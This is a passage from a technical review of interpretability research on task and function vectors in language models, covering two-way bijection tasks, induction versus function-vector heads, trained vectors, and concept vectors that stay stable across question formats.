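$$\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

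which swaps the two vectors correctly. If we add the demonstrations together first, we get the single example $(1,1) \to (1,1)$. The estimate is then a matrix of four ones, and it sends both $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ to $(1,1)$, halfway between the two answers.

No choice of weights would help, and the proof is short. Suppose a rank-one matrix $W$ swaps two non-zero vectors, so that $y = Wx$ and $x = Wy$. Both are outputs of $W$, so both are multiples of the same vector, and we can write $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Then

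$$x = Wy = W(cx) = c\,Wx = c\,y = c^2 x$$

so $c^2 = 1$, and either $y = x$ or $y = -x$. Both of these are possible. The matrix $xx^\top / \lVert x\rVert^2$ leaves $x$ where it is, and its negative swaps $x$ and $-x$.

Dong and colleagues also looked for signs of the same mechanism in a real language model by measuring which attention links most affect the answer. At layer 10, each output token drew mainly on its own input-output pair, and at layer 12 the final arrow drew on all the outputs. The best layer for injecting a task vector was 13. This order fits their account, but it would also fit almost any account in which the arrow collects information from the demonstrations.

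A comparison in Llama 13B bears more directly on the conjecture. A vector from prompts with ten demonstrations averaged 72.3% over five groups of tasks, about the same as two ordinary demonstrations (72.9%). On grammar tasks it scored 85.2%, compared with 56.2% for one ordinary demonstration. So if the vector is a demonstration, it is much better than a typical pair from the prompt, and "representative" seems the better word for it.

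### Tasks that run in both directions

The proof suggests where to look for failures. Dong and colleagues mixed tasks with their own reverse, as in "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", where the right answer is "d". Every query has one correct answer, but the model has to notice which side the query is on. They call these bijection tasks. The table gives accuracy in Llama 7B with ten demonstrations ("ex.") and with the task vector alone ("vec."):

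| Pair | Forward, ex. | Forward, vec. | Reverse, ex. | Reverse, vec. | Both, ex. | Both, vec. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| English and French | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| English and Italian | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| English and Spanish | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Present and "-ing" form | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
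| Present and past | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Present and past participle | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Singular and plural | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.51 |

The letter-case task gives the clearest result. The vector works for converting to uppercase or to lowercase separately. When the task mixes both directions, the demonstrations still give perfect accuracy, but the vector's accuracy is only 0.55. Dong and colleagues report that the vector usually produces the right letter, with its case more or less random. A vector that always produced capitals would also score about half, so accuracy alone can't show whether the case is random or always the same.

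In the other rows, accuracy with demonstrations is also much lower on the mixture. On the past tense, it falls from 0.98 and 0.99 for the separate directions to 0.52 when they are mixed. Part of the vector's low score therefore reflects a task that is hard for Llama 7B even with demonstrations. But mixing the directions lowers the vector's score proportionally more than it lowers the score with demonstrations. The vector reaches 51 to 67% of the score with demonstrations on the eight mixtures, compared with roughly 70 to 100% on the one-way tasks.

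Two tasks avoided this failure. Copying a letter scored 1.00 with demonstrations and 0.98 with the vector, and opposites scored 0.83 and 0.73. Dong and colleagues match these tasks with the two exceptions in the proof, $y = x$ for copying and $y = -x$ for opposites. The match is good for copying but loose for opposites. "Hot" and "cold" are both adjectives about temperature, and there is no particular reason why a model should represent one as the exact negative of the other.

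There is a more basic difficulty with carrying the proof over to language models. A rank-one matrix sends every input to a multiple of one vector, so it couldn't name capitals either, because Paris and Tokyo would have to lie on the same line. Taken literally, the theory rules out most of the one-way tasks at which task vectors succeed. A language model must get more out of the vector than the linear model would, presumably because its own weights supply the facts about each country. The limit is also sensitive to the set-up. Suppose each lower-case letter is $l + c$ and its capital is $l - c$, where $c$ is the same for all letters, has length one and is perpendicular to every $l$. Then the map

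$$x \;\mapsto\; x - 2\,(c \cdot x)\,c$$

swaps every letter with its capital. It is only a rank-one correction, added to the input in the way that layers add their output to the residual stream. The proof is correct for the linear model, then, and it led Dong and colleagues to a real failure, but it does not explain that failure in Llama 7B.

A simpler explanation may be enough. When the demonstrations are in the prompt and the query is "D", the model can give more weight to pairs like "B → b", whose input is also a capital. A saved vector cannot adjust to the query because the model computed it before it was given the query. Hendel and colleagues' equation would then fail, since the relevant information in the demonstrations depends on $x$. The opposites task would avoid this problem because "give the opposite" is the same instruction for either word in a pair.

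The letter-case result is evidence against task vectors being reusable parts that combine easily. Llama 7B has a working vector for each direction and can do the mixed task from examples, but the single vector from the mixed prompt does not combine the two rules with a choice between them. Using more vectors helps a little. Dong and colleagues injected a separate task vector at every arrow of a prompt that still had its demonstrations. With four demonstrations in Llama 13B, accuracy on two-way tasks rose from 67.2% with no vector to 70.4% with one and 72.5% with several. But each extra vector came from another full prompt, so some gain was likely anyway. Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026), in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, likewise found that complex tasks rely on several vectors, each specific to a subtask.

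### How the examples add up

Wang and colleagues measured something close to the weights in the conjectured blend when they split a function vector, not a full hidden state, into one part per demonstration. Their good fit is informative because the fitted weights stay the same across prompts. What a head writes is a weighted sum of what it reads, but those weights normally change with every prompt.

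In one control, Wang and colleagues replaced each prompt's parts with parts from other prompts for the same task. The cosine similarity with the real vector was still often 0.80 to 0.85, compared with 0.925 or more with the correct parts. In a second control, they scrambled the directions of the parts, and the similarity fell to almost zero. So most of a function vector's direction seems to be common to all prompts for a task, and a smaller share comes from the particular examples.

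The weights themselves depend on how informative each example is. In a past-tense prompt, "let → let" could equally be an instance of copying, while "make → made" could not. Wang and colleagues built prompts with five pairs in which only the second and fourth were clear, and fitted the weights in Gemma 2 2B. They did this once with attention between the examples blocked, and once with the model running normally, so that later examples could draw on earlier ones:

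| | Pair 1 (unclear) | Pair 2 (clear) | Pair 3 (unclear) | Pair 4 (clear) | Pair 5 (unclear) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples kept apart | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Normal run | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

When the examples are kept apart, later pairs mostly have more weight, and the last has the most even though it is an unclear pair. In the normal run, the clear pairs have most of the weight and the last pair has none. The function-vector heads also attend more to the clear pairs in the normal run. In prompts with ten pairs, three of them clear, the share of attention on the clear pairs rose from 32% to 61%.

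An attention head separately computes how much weight to give each position and what content to take from it. Wang and colleagues took one of these from the normal run and the other from the run with the examples kept apart, to see which improved the function vector. Better weighting raised the vector's accuracy appreciably in 146 of 180 combinations of model, unclear task and prompt arrangement. Better content did so in 56, and in only three of those did it help without better weighting. They then replaced either the demonstrations or the query when computing the head's attention weights. Replacing the demonstrations did far more damage on most of the unclear tasks. The exception was capitalising words, where replacing the query did more.

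This does not fit well with the linear model, in which an example counts for more when its input resembles the query. In real models, the heads seem to favour examples that make the task clear. Wang and colleagues therefore sketched a different theoretical model, with ordinary non-linear attention and only two possible tasks. They proved that the best solution gives every clear example of a task the same vector and puts less attention on unclear examples.

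Additive parts also give a reason, unrelated to rank, to expect trouble with two-way tasks. In a prompt that mixes "a → A" with "B → b", each pair is clear, but half of them would contribute a part for capitals and half a part for small letters. The sum would contain both parts, with nothing to indicate which one applies to the next query. Wang and colleagues did not test two-way tasks, so this is only a prediction based on their results.

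### Training a vector instead of extracting one

All the vectors so far come out of the model's own activations. If they fail on a task, the reason could be that no single vector would work, or just that the model does not produce a good one. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, avoided the second problem by training the vector. They start with a vector $\theta$, add it to the hidden state of a prompt without demonstrations, and adjust it by gradient descent to make the correct answer $y$ more probable:

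$$\min_{\theta}\; -\log p(y \mid x, \theta)$$

The model's weights stay fixed, and only the numbers in $\theta$ change.

Trained vectors added at layer 16 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B averaged 83.5% accuracy on seven tasks. At the same layer, a task vector in the style of Hendel and colleagues reached 37.8% and a function vector 37.3%, while eight demonstrations gave slightly under 80%. The trained vectors also worked in other places. When added at the fourth token of the prompt instead of the last, they reached 78.4%, while the extracted vectors reached less than 3%.

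The comparison is uneven, since an extracted vector comes from prompts with a handful of demonstrations, while the trained vector for opposites here used 240 words for training and another 160 to decide when to stop. Yang and colleagues present the method as an alternative to fine-tuning that needs fewer resources. They measured how much one vector can do, which may be much more than a model does with the examples in its prompt. In *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, Saglam, Hu and colleagues took a middle course, keeping the outputs of the model's attention heads and using gradient descent only to find each head's weight in the sum.

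Yang and colleagues got useful accuracy from vectors trained for late layers, which changes the earlier suggestion that the middle layers have to respond to a vector. That suggestion came from extracted vectors, which stop working when researchers add them late in the model. The logit lens decodes the trained late-layer vectors into words related to the task, such as the possible answers, but decodes vectors trained for early layers mostly into unrelated words. A late vector apparently pushes the model directly towards the answer words, while an early one depends on later layers to turn it in that direction.

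It is less clear how far such a vector represents a task and how far it represents a set of answers. Yang and colleagues trained one on SNLI, a dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another, and applied it to their other tasks. It scored 46.2% on RTE, which asks the same question, and at most 1.3% on the rest. They attribute this to the answer words, which SNLI and RTE share. But the two datasets also share a task, so we cannot tell from this experiment which explanation is right. Combining some vectors does seem possible. When they added a vector for English to French to one for masculine to feminine, the sum turned "actor" into "actrice" and did better on such pairs than demonstrations did.

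Yang and colleagues found that a trained vector has a close to linear effect on the final hidden state. They fitted a single matrix that predicts the change in the final state from the injected vector, and the prediction is the same for every query. They did this on film reviews, where a uniform push towards both "positive" and "negative" is enough because the review can determine which one the model outputs. A uniform push could not produce opposites, for the same reason that a fixed offset between words could not, so the finding probably doesn't extend to tasks where the answer changes with every query.

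None of the tasks in this study mixes a rule with its reverse, so the study does not show whether a trained vector can avoid the limit that Dong and colleagues found. Opposites come closest, but they were already an exception to that limit. A trained vector need not be a blend of demonstrations, so the argument from rank one does not apply to it. But it is the same for every query, and it cannot favour the examples that suit the query because there are none. A single vector may still be enough, since one vector takes a model from "hot" to "cold" and from "cold" to "hot". Perhaps this works only when the model already has one operation that covers both directions. Training a vector on mixed upper and lower case in Llama 7B would be a good test, because there the demonstrations give a perfect score and the extracted vector gets 0.55.

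## Which heads carry the task, and how they arise in training

Function vectors come from a few attention heads. Researchers had earlier credited in-context learning to a different kind, induction heads. These only copy from earlier text, yet in several studies models learned much less from examples without them. Yin and Steinhardt's *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) therefore compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B.

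### Two scores for every head

A head's induction score comes from running each model on 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. If the sequence begins "river seven glass", an induction head should attend to "seven" when the model reaches "river" for the second time. The score is the share of the head's attention that goes to the right token, averaged over 1,000 sequences. Because the tokens are random, knowing the language doesn't help. A head's function-vector score is its average indirect effect.

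They then compared the top 2% of heads on each score, about 20 heads in a model with 1,024. In seven of the 12 models the two sets shared no heads, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15%, or one to three heads in a model of that size. Two random sets would share 2% on average. Induction heads are mostly in the early and middle layers, and function-vector heads are slightly deeper.

The two scores are still correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads are at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads rank about as high for the function-vector score. In a model with 1,024 heads, that is roughly 50th to 100th place, which is outside the top 20 but far above a typical head. Removing one kind of head therefore tends to remove some of the other kind's ability too.

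### Removing one kind and keeping the other

Yin and Steinhardt removed a head by replacing its output with its average over the task prompts, which erased any information specific to the current prompt. They removed between 1 and 20% of the heads, in order of score, and compared the drop in accuracy with that from removing random heads. They scored the heads on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others, with ten demonstrations in each prompt.

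Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads did, especially in the larger models. Removing induction heads still reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, and the gap between function-vector and induction heads narrowed as more heads were removed. This may be because both kinds of head matter, or because the two lists share more heads as they get longer.

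To separate the effects of the two kinds of heads, Yin and Steinhardt repeated the experiment, but kept the top 2% of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion weights, removing the remaining induction heads did about as much damage as removing random heads, while removing the remaining function-vector heads still reduced accuracy a great deal. The harm that earlier studies attributed to losing induction heads probably came from a few heads that score high on both measures.

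This control is only partial, because it protects just the top 2%. A head at the 95th percentile for the function-vector score can still be on the list of induction heads to remove. That strengthens the result for induction heads, since performance barely dropped even though some moderately useful function-vector heads were removed too. But the function-vector list can also contain heads with fairly strong induction behaviour, so induction may account for part of the damage from removing those heads.

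In the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million weights, removing function-vector heads does about as much damage as removing induction heads. In larger models it does more, and the gap widens with size. The earlier case for induction heads rested largely on small models and on a different measure, how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, removing induction heads does more damage than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million weights, although the difference shrinks with size.

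The reversal makes sense because ordinary text repeats itself. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, found that 31.7% of the tokens in their training text had already followed the same preceding token earlier in the passage. A model could predict these tokens by finding the earlier occurrence of the preceding token and copying what came next. Induction heads are useful for this, regardless of how much they help the model follow examples.

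*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent replication using three models that each pass text through 36 layers. The first was trained in the ordinary way, the second grew from four layers during training by copying blocks of its own layers, and the third runs one block of eight layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did. But when the researchers removed many heads, the grown and looped models depended more on induction heads than the ordinary one did, so size is not the only thing that affects how much a model relies on each type of head.

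### From induction head to function-vector head

Pythia's developers published copies of the models saved during training, so Yin and Steinhardt could score the same heads at eight points in the training of seven models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000, and their scores rose slowly until training ended. Accuracy on prompts with examples began to improve around the time induction heads appeared and kept improving.

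When induction heads form seems to depend little on the size of the model. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, could predict it from the batch size and the length of the training texts alone. Adler and colleagues replaced the attention in Pythia models with its average over a large body of text. This did no harm up to about step 100, but began to hurt in the period before induction heads formed, at the same point in models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion weights.

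Many heads that end up as strong function-vector heads start with high induction scores, comparable to those of specialised induction heads. Their induction scores then fall during training while their function-vector scores rise. Yin and Steinhardt saw no heads change in the opposite direction, since the heads that finished as induction heads had low function-vector scores throughout.

Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures about why some function-vector heads start with high induction scores and then lose them. The first is that models learn induction early and replace it once they have a better mechanism. This doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had a high induction score. The second is that function-vector heads combine induction with something else, and their induction scores fall as their attention patterns become more varied. Yin and Steinhardt think this fits poorly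 with their removal experiments, where removing function-vector heads outside the top 2% for induction still seriously hurt performance. But those heads can still have fairly high induction scores, which weakens the objection.

Both conjectures rest on correlations, and Yin and Steinhardt suggested suppressing induction during training as a test. Şahin and colleagues did nearly that, training one model with a billion weights in the ordinary way and another with errors ignored on every token it could have predicted by copying. By step 5,000, the ordinary model could repeat a random sequence with 93.7% accuracy and the altered one with 13.3%. A control model, trained with errors ignored on the same number of randomly chosen tokens, reached 93.5%. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads had an induction score above 0.8 at some point, compared with one in the altered model.

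The altered model still learned from examples. On 34 tasks designed so that the answer is not in the prompt, it averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. When Şahin and colleagues also excluded demonstrations that happened to have the same answer as the query, the altered model averaged 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. Function-vector heads still developed in the altered model and still mattered for these tasks. So a model does not need many strong induction heads to develop function-vector heads. Weak induction could still be a starting point, since the altered model kept some of it.

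Function-vector heads also emerged later than induction heads in Kapl and colleagues' models. Six of the 12 strongest function-vector heads in the grown model descend from two heads in its original four layers. The six began as copies and then trained separately.

### Models that learn without a usable vector

A pretrained model has seen so much text that it is hard to say why it forms a task vector. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, instead trained small transformers from scratch on artificial tasks. In the main task, each prompt has a hidden list of six numbers $w$, which the model has to work out from examples. The answer to an input $x$ is $w \cdot x$. After training, they copied the hidden state from a prompt with examples into one without, as Hendel and colleagues had done.

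In a model with three layers, the copied vector reduced the mean squared error to about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random predictions, but it worked less well than the examples themselves. A vector formed only when the training prompts began with a placeholder token to receive it and put each output directly after its input. When the researchers put an extra token between input and output, like Hendel and colleagues' arrow, they found no sign of a vector. They suggest that a language model has already learned a meaning for the arrow, whereas the extra token serves no purpose in a model trained from scratch.

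Deeper models learned the tasks but spread the task information over several layers. With eight layers, the copied vector was almost useless, even though the model did well when given examples. In-context learning therefore does not require a single vector transferable to another prompt.

Yang, Lin and colleagues could make such a vector form by adding a term to the training objective:

$$\ell\big(M(P_i),\, f(x_{i+1})\big) \;+\; \ell\big(M([z, x_{\text{test}}];\,\tau),\, f(x_{\text{test}})\big)$$

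The first term is the usual error on the next answer, given the prompt $P_i$ with $i$ examples. The second is the error on a new query when the model $M$ has only the placeholder $z$, the query and the vector $\tau$ from a chosen layer. Models trained with this second term did about as well with the vector as with the examples, unless the chosen layer was one of the first. They also did as well as ordinary models, or better, on some prompts unlike those in training. For example, they handled a change of rule partway through a prompt much better. A compact task vector may therefore be useful to a model that doesn't form one on its own.

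### Recognising the answers and choosing between them

In a film-review task, one head might help by making the model more likely to answer "positive" or "negative" rather than some other word, and another by making it more likely to choose the right one of the two. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) calls these effects task recognition and task learning, and scores every head on each.

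The output layer has a vector $w_y$ for every word $y$, and a hidden state that points along $w_y$ makes that word more probable. Let $P$ be the projection onto the space spanned by the vectors of the possible labels, $a$ what the head writes, and $y^*$ the correct label. The scores are

$$\text{recognition} = \lVert P a\rVert, \qquad \text{learning} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{y \ne y^*}\; a \cdot (w_{y^*} - w_{y})}{\lVert P a\rVert}$$

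Suppose the vector for "positive" is (1, 0, 0), the vector for "negative" is (0, 1, 0), and the review is positive. A head that writes (3, 3, 1) has a recognition score of $\sqrt{18}$, or about 4.2, and a learning score of 0, because it favours both labels equally. A head that writes (1, 0, 4) scores 1 on both measures, because it has only a small effect on the labels, all of it on the correct one.

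Yang, Cho and Inoue tested this on seven classification datasets, mainly with Llama 3 8B and eight demonstrations per prompt. Removing the top 3% of recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were one of the possible labels from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy collapsed too. Removing the top learning heads reduced accuracy by about 30% but the share of valid answers by only about 10%. Recognition heads attend more to the labels in the demonstrations, while learning heads attend more to the query.

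Induction heads overlap much more with recognition heads than with learning heads, and removing them did similar damage. This seems to contradict Yin and Steinhardt, probably for two reasons. The right label usually appears somewhere in the prompt in these datasets, so copying labels is useful. Yang, Cho and Inoue also removed heads that rank highly on more than one score.

Adler and colleagues' results for GPT-2 small suggest that a vector can carry recognition without learning. With a vector for capitals and no demonstrations, the model answered all 120 test queries with a capital city, but only one answer was correct. Larger models, such as Gemma 2 2B, mostly gave the right capital with the better vectors.

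Recognition also seems to matter most for vectors in classification tasks. When prompts had no demonstrations, injecting the summed output of the recognition heads brought accuracy close to the level with demonstrations, while the learning heads' output helped less. The learning heads' output worked better for writing a film review with a given sentiment, a task with no fixed list of answers to recognise.

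The recognition heads recur across the seven datasets, whereas the learning heads vary widely. The model therefore uses the same heads across datasets to work out which answers are possible, and more specialised heads to apply the rule that picks one.

### Finding the heads without a causal search

To choose heads without patching, Adler and colleagues average what a head writes at the final colon of a task's prompts, $\bar z$, and subtract $\hat z$, their estimate of what the head usually writes at a colon in ordinary text:

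$$r = \bar z - \hat z$$

They keep the ten heads with the longest $r$. The injected vector can then be the sum of these differences or, as in Todd and colleagues' method, the sum of the plain averages.

In Gemma 2 2B, which has 208 heads, this list shared only two or three of its ten heads with the causal list for the same task. The causal heads are mostly in layers 12 to 15 and the others in layers 6 to 9. The table gives accuracy without demonstrations for each combination of heads and vectors:

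| Task | Causal heads, plain averages | Causal heads, differences | Mean-field heads, plain averages | Mean-field heads, differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Capitals | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Past tense | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Country to language | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Country to currency | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| English to French | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

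Averaged over the six tasks, Todd and colleagues' recipe (the first column of figures) scores 0.38 and Adler and colleagues' (the last) scores 0.39, so neither is better overall. The mean-field heads fail completely on capitals and currencies, which the average doesn't show. The best combination takes the heads from the causal search and the vectors from the subtraction, and averages 0.58. This is plausible because the subtraction removes whatever a head writes at every colon and leaves more of what is specific to the task.

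The two methods agree better in GPT-J. There the mean-field list included seven of Todd and colleagues' ten heads for opposites, five for capitals and four for past tenses. The two lists gave accuracies within 0.03 of each other, while ten random heads gave almost none. Since different sets of ten heads work about equally well, the task information in GPT-J is probably spread over more heads than either list contains.

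### The same heads for different tasks

The usual ranking of heads averages over tasks, so it cannot show whether different tasks use the same heads. Yin and Steinhardt's split gives some evidence that they do, because heads chosen on 26 tasks also mattered for 19 others. Adler and colleagues checked this more directly by running the causal search separately for each task. In GPT-J, their searches found seven of Todd and colleagues' ten heads for opposites, eight for capitals and seven for past tenses. In Gemma 2 2B, the same head came first on all six tasks, and six others kept recurring. This is good evidence that the models use a common mechanism to carry task information, at least for tasks with short answers.

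This sharing has limits. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) tested models that replace some or all attention with a running memory. In all but one, the top heads for recalling facts were largely different from those for tasks about a text in the prompt. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines prompts in which every sum is one too high, as in "1+1=3". The heads that add the extra one each contribute a different piece of that operation, and they are separate from the function-vector heads. According to *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), the heads that respond alike to a task in different formats are also mostly different from the function-vector heads.

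Even a head that serves several tasks may not play the same role in each. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found that some candidate function-vector heads in three Pythia models support the right answer while others suppress it. Removing the suppressors raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, but the same heads could support the right answer in another task. This counts against treating them as primitives, which should keep the same role across tasks. It is also a problem for a plain sum of heads, which gives supporters and suppressors the same weight. Saglam and colleagues avoid this by learning weights that can be negative.

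Tasks can share heads without sharing the contents of their vectors. In the invented example with heads A and B, both tasks use both heads, but knowing the vector for opposites, (2, 3), is not enough to work out the vector for capitals, (0, 2). To find out whether vectors have parts in common, researchers have to compare the vectors themselves, both between presentations of one task and between related tasks.

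## The same task in another format

In the tests so far, the model did much the same job on every prompt. Hendel and colleagues changed only the demonstrations and the dummy query, and in the 20 other layouts that Todd and colleagues tried, the model still had to answer one word with another. A multiple-choice question changes the model's job more. For the word "spherical", the options are (a) "unconstitutional", (b) "flat", (c) "demand" and (d) "healthy", and the correct answer is "b". The relation is still "opposite", so if a model has one reusable part for that relation, much of its representation of the task should stay the same.

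### Seven relations in three formats

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson tested this in *Causality ≠ Invariance*. They used seven relations: opposites, synonyms, categories (apple → fruit), causes and effects (rain → wet), translation, past tenses and plurals. Each relation came in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English. There were 50 prompts for each relation in each format, or 1,050 in total. The models were Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

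They ranked the attention heads by average indirect effect, as Todd and colleagues had, but averaged over all three formats. Then they summed the top heads' outputs on each prompt to get one function vector per prompt, and measured the cosine similarity between every pair of vectors.

In Llama 3.1 70B, the vectors group by question type rather than by relation. Vectors from prompts with the same question type have an average similarity of 0.90, while vectors for the same relation from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts have a similarity close to zero. Changing the language matters less. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, an earlier preprint by Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), found that vectors from open-ended prompts still grouped by relation when the language changed.

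The multiple-choice vectors still formed their own group when the model answered with the chosen word instead of a letter, so having to output a letter doesn't fully explain why they differ. The preprint suggests another reason, which is that the function-vector heads were most sensitive to whether the model had to find its answer in the prompt or produce it from memory.

The previous section left open whether heads that serve several tasks also write similar outputs. Three heads in Llama 3.1 70B were in the top ten for all three formats, but their outputs for the same relation were again nearly orthogonal across question types. On multiple-choice prompts alone, their outputs grouped by relation.

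### Choosing heads by what they represent

Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads that do represent a relation in the same way in every format. They used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. For each head, they took the cosine similarity between its outputs on every pair of prompts, and checked whether pairs with the same relation had the higher similarities. The score is a rank correlation $\rho$ over all pairs of prompts $p$ and $q$:

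$$\text{score}(\ell, j) = \rho\Big(\cos\big(a_{\ell j}(p),\, a_{\ell j}(q)\big),\; \text{same}(p, q)\Big)$$

where $\text{same}(p,q)$ is 1 if the two prompts share a relation and 0 otherwise. With 1,050 prompts there are 550,725 pairs. An invented example with four prompts and two heads shows what the score rewards:

| Pair of prompts | Same relation | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites open-ended, opposites multiple-choice | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
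| Categories open-ended, categories multiple-choice | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Opposites open-ended, categories open-ended | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Opposites multiple-choice, categories multiple-choice | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Opposites open-ended, categories multiple-choice | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Opposites multiple-choice, categories open-ended | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Head A mainly tracks the format and scores 0, while Head B mainly tracks the relation and scores about 0.87. The researchers summed the outputs of the highest-scoring heads and called the result a concept vector. They built it the same way as a function vector, except that they chose heads by what the heads represent rather than by their effect on the answer.

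The concept vectors grouped by relation across formats, though they kept some trace of the question type. The heads they came from were in similar layers to the function-vector heads but were mostly different. The top five heads in the two rankings did not overlap in any of the four models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two top-100 lists shared 28 heads, whereas two random lists of 100 from the model's 1,024 heads would share about ten.

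Activation patching missed the concept-vector heads even when it was done across formats. Opiełka and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 70B, in case the heads had been missed only because earlier patching stayed within one format. They saved head outputs from prompts in one format and patched them into scrambled prompts in another, trying all six combinations. Each time, patching identified between one and four of the usual top five function-vector heads and no concept-vector heads.

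One head's output from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the right answer by as much as 0.23 in scrambled open-ended English prompts. So the output can give the model usable information about the relation in the other format, even though the vectors from the two formats point in very different directions. But the largest effect of open-ended outputs on multiple-choice prompts was only 0.02.

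### Steering with "salty"

The next test used prompts that combined two tasks. Each prompt had three examples of one relation, such as opposites, followed by two examples of English-to-French translation and then a query. Without intervention, the models tend to translate the query. Opiełka and colleagues added a vector for the first relation at the last token and measured how the probabilities changed.

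For the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave "sa", the start of the French "salé", a probability of 49%, and "sweet" only 2%. The table shows the largest gains, in percentage points, for vectors representing opposites:

| Format behind the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16 | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8 |
| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9 |
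| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53, "A" +1 | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12 |

The fragments "su" and "dou" are the first letters of "sucré" and "doux", so the function vector from French prompts produces French opposites. The function vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly produces the bracket that comes before an option letter. The concept vectors favour "sweet" in all three cases.

Across the seven relations, function vectors generally had the larger effect when they came from open-ended English prompts, the same format as the examples of the first relation. Their effect often fell when they came from another format, especially multiple choice. The concept vectors' effects were smaller but varied less with format. When the prompts were in Spanish, a concept vector from English examples led the model to give the Spanish opposite. The vector apparently strengthens the relation, while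 the prompt determines the language.

The strength of the injection may explain part of the bracket effect. The chosen settings multiplied the vectors by 10 or 15, whereas Todd and colleagues used the original size. In the 2025 preprint, function vectors worked best at their original size and concept vectors at ten times theirs. A strong injection could amplify any information about the format in a function vector.

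Concept vectors seem reusable, as a primitive must be, but they have almost no effect on zero-shot prompts. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that a concept vector can strengthen a relation already in the prompt but cannot introduce one. Perhaps the concept-vector heads detect the relation and the function-vector heads act on it, or perhaps the concept-vector heads are a backup that ordinary prompts don't need. The preprint also reports that concept vectors often represent the right relation when the model answers wrongly, which fits either explanation.

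Not every relation has a concept vector. The preprint reports none for "previous" and "next". The experiments used lists (Monday → Tuesday) and a puzzle in which the model had to pick the item after an asterisk in a row of words or letters. The vectors grouped by the kind of item or by familiar lists such as the weekdays. This is weaker evidence against a shared representation than it seems, because the two tasks are rather different. The list answer comes from memory, while the puzzle answer depends on where things are in the prompt.

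### One translation vector for many languages

Function vectors from the French and Spanish prompts do seem to share a general signal for a foreign language, because vectors from Spanish prompts raised the probability of French translations almost as much as vectors from French prompts did. Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) studied this signal in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*. They took function vectors from English–French, English–German and English–Spanish word pairs in three models with 2 to 3 billion weights. They injected each vector into prompts containing only an English word, and measured how far the correct translation in each of ten languages moved up the model's list of likely next tokens.

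The translations ranked higher in all ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, although each vector came from prompts with a single target language. Given the query "password", Gemma 2 2B gave more probability to the Italian, French, Spanish and Russian words for it. Six to eight of the ten highest-ranked heads, depending on the model, were the same for all the language pairs. Removing the vector's direction from the hidden state made translation worse but changed scores on other standard tests by at most one or two points.

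So the vector for English to French seems to represent something closer to "translate" than "translate into French". It could plausibly be a reusable part, at least among closely related tasks. But moving up the list is a lenient measure, because a word that rises from 10,000th place to 5,000th is still far from being the model's answer. The results also don't show how the model chooses French when a prompt calls for it.

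### Eight wordings of one task

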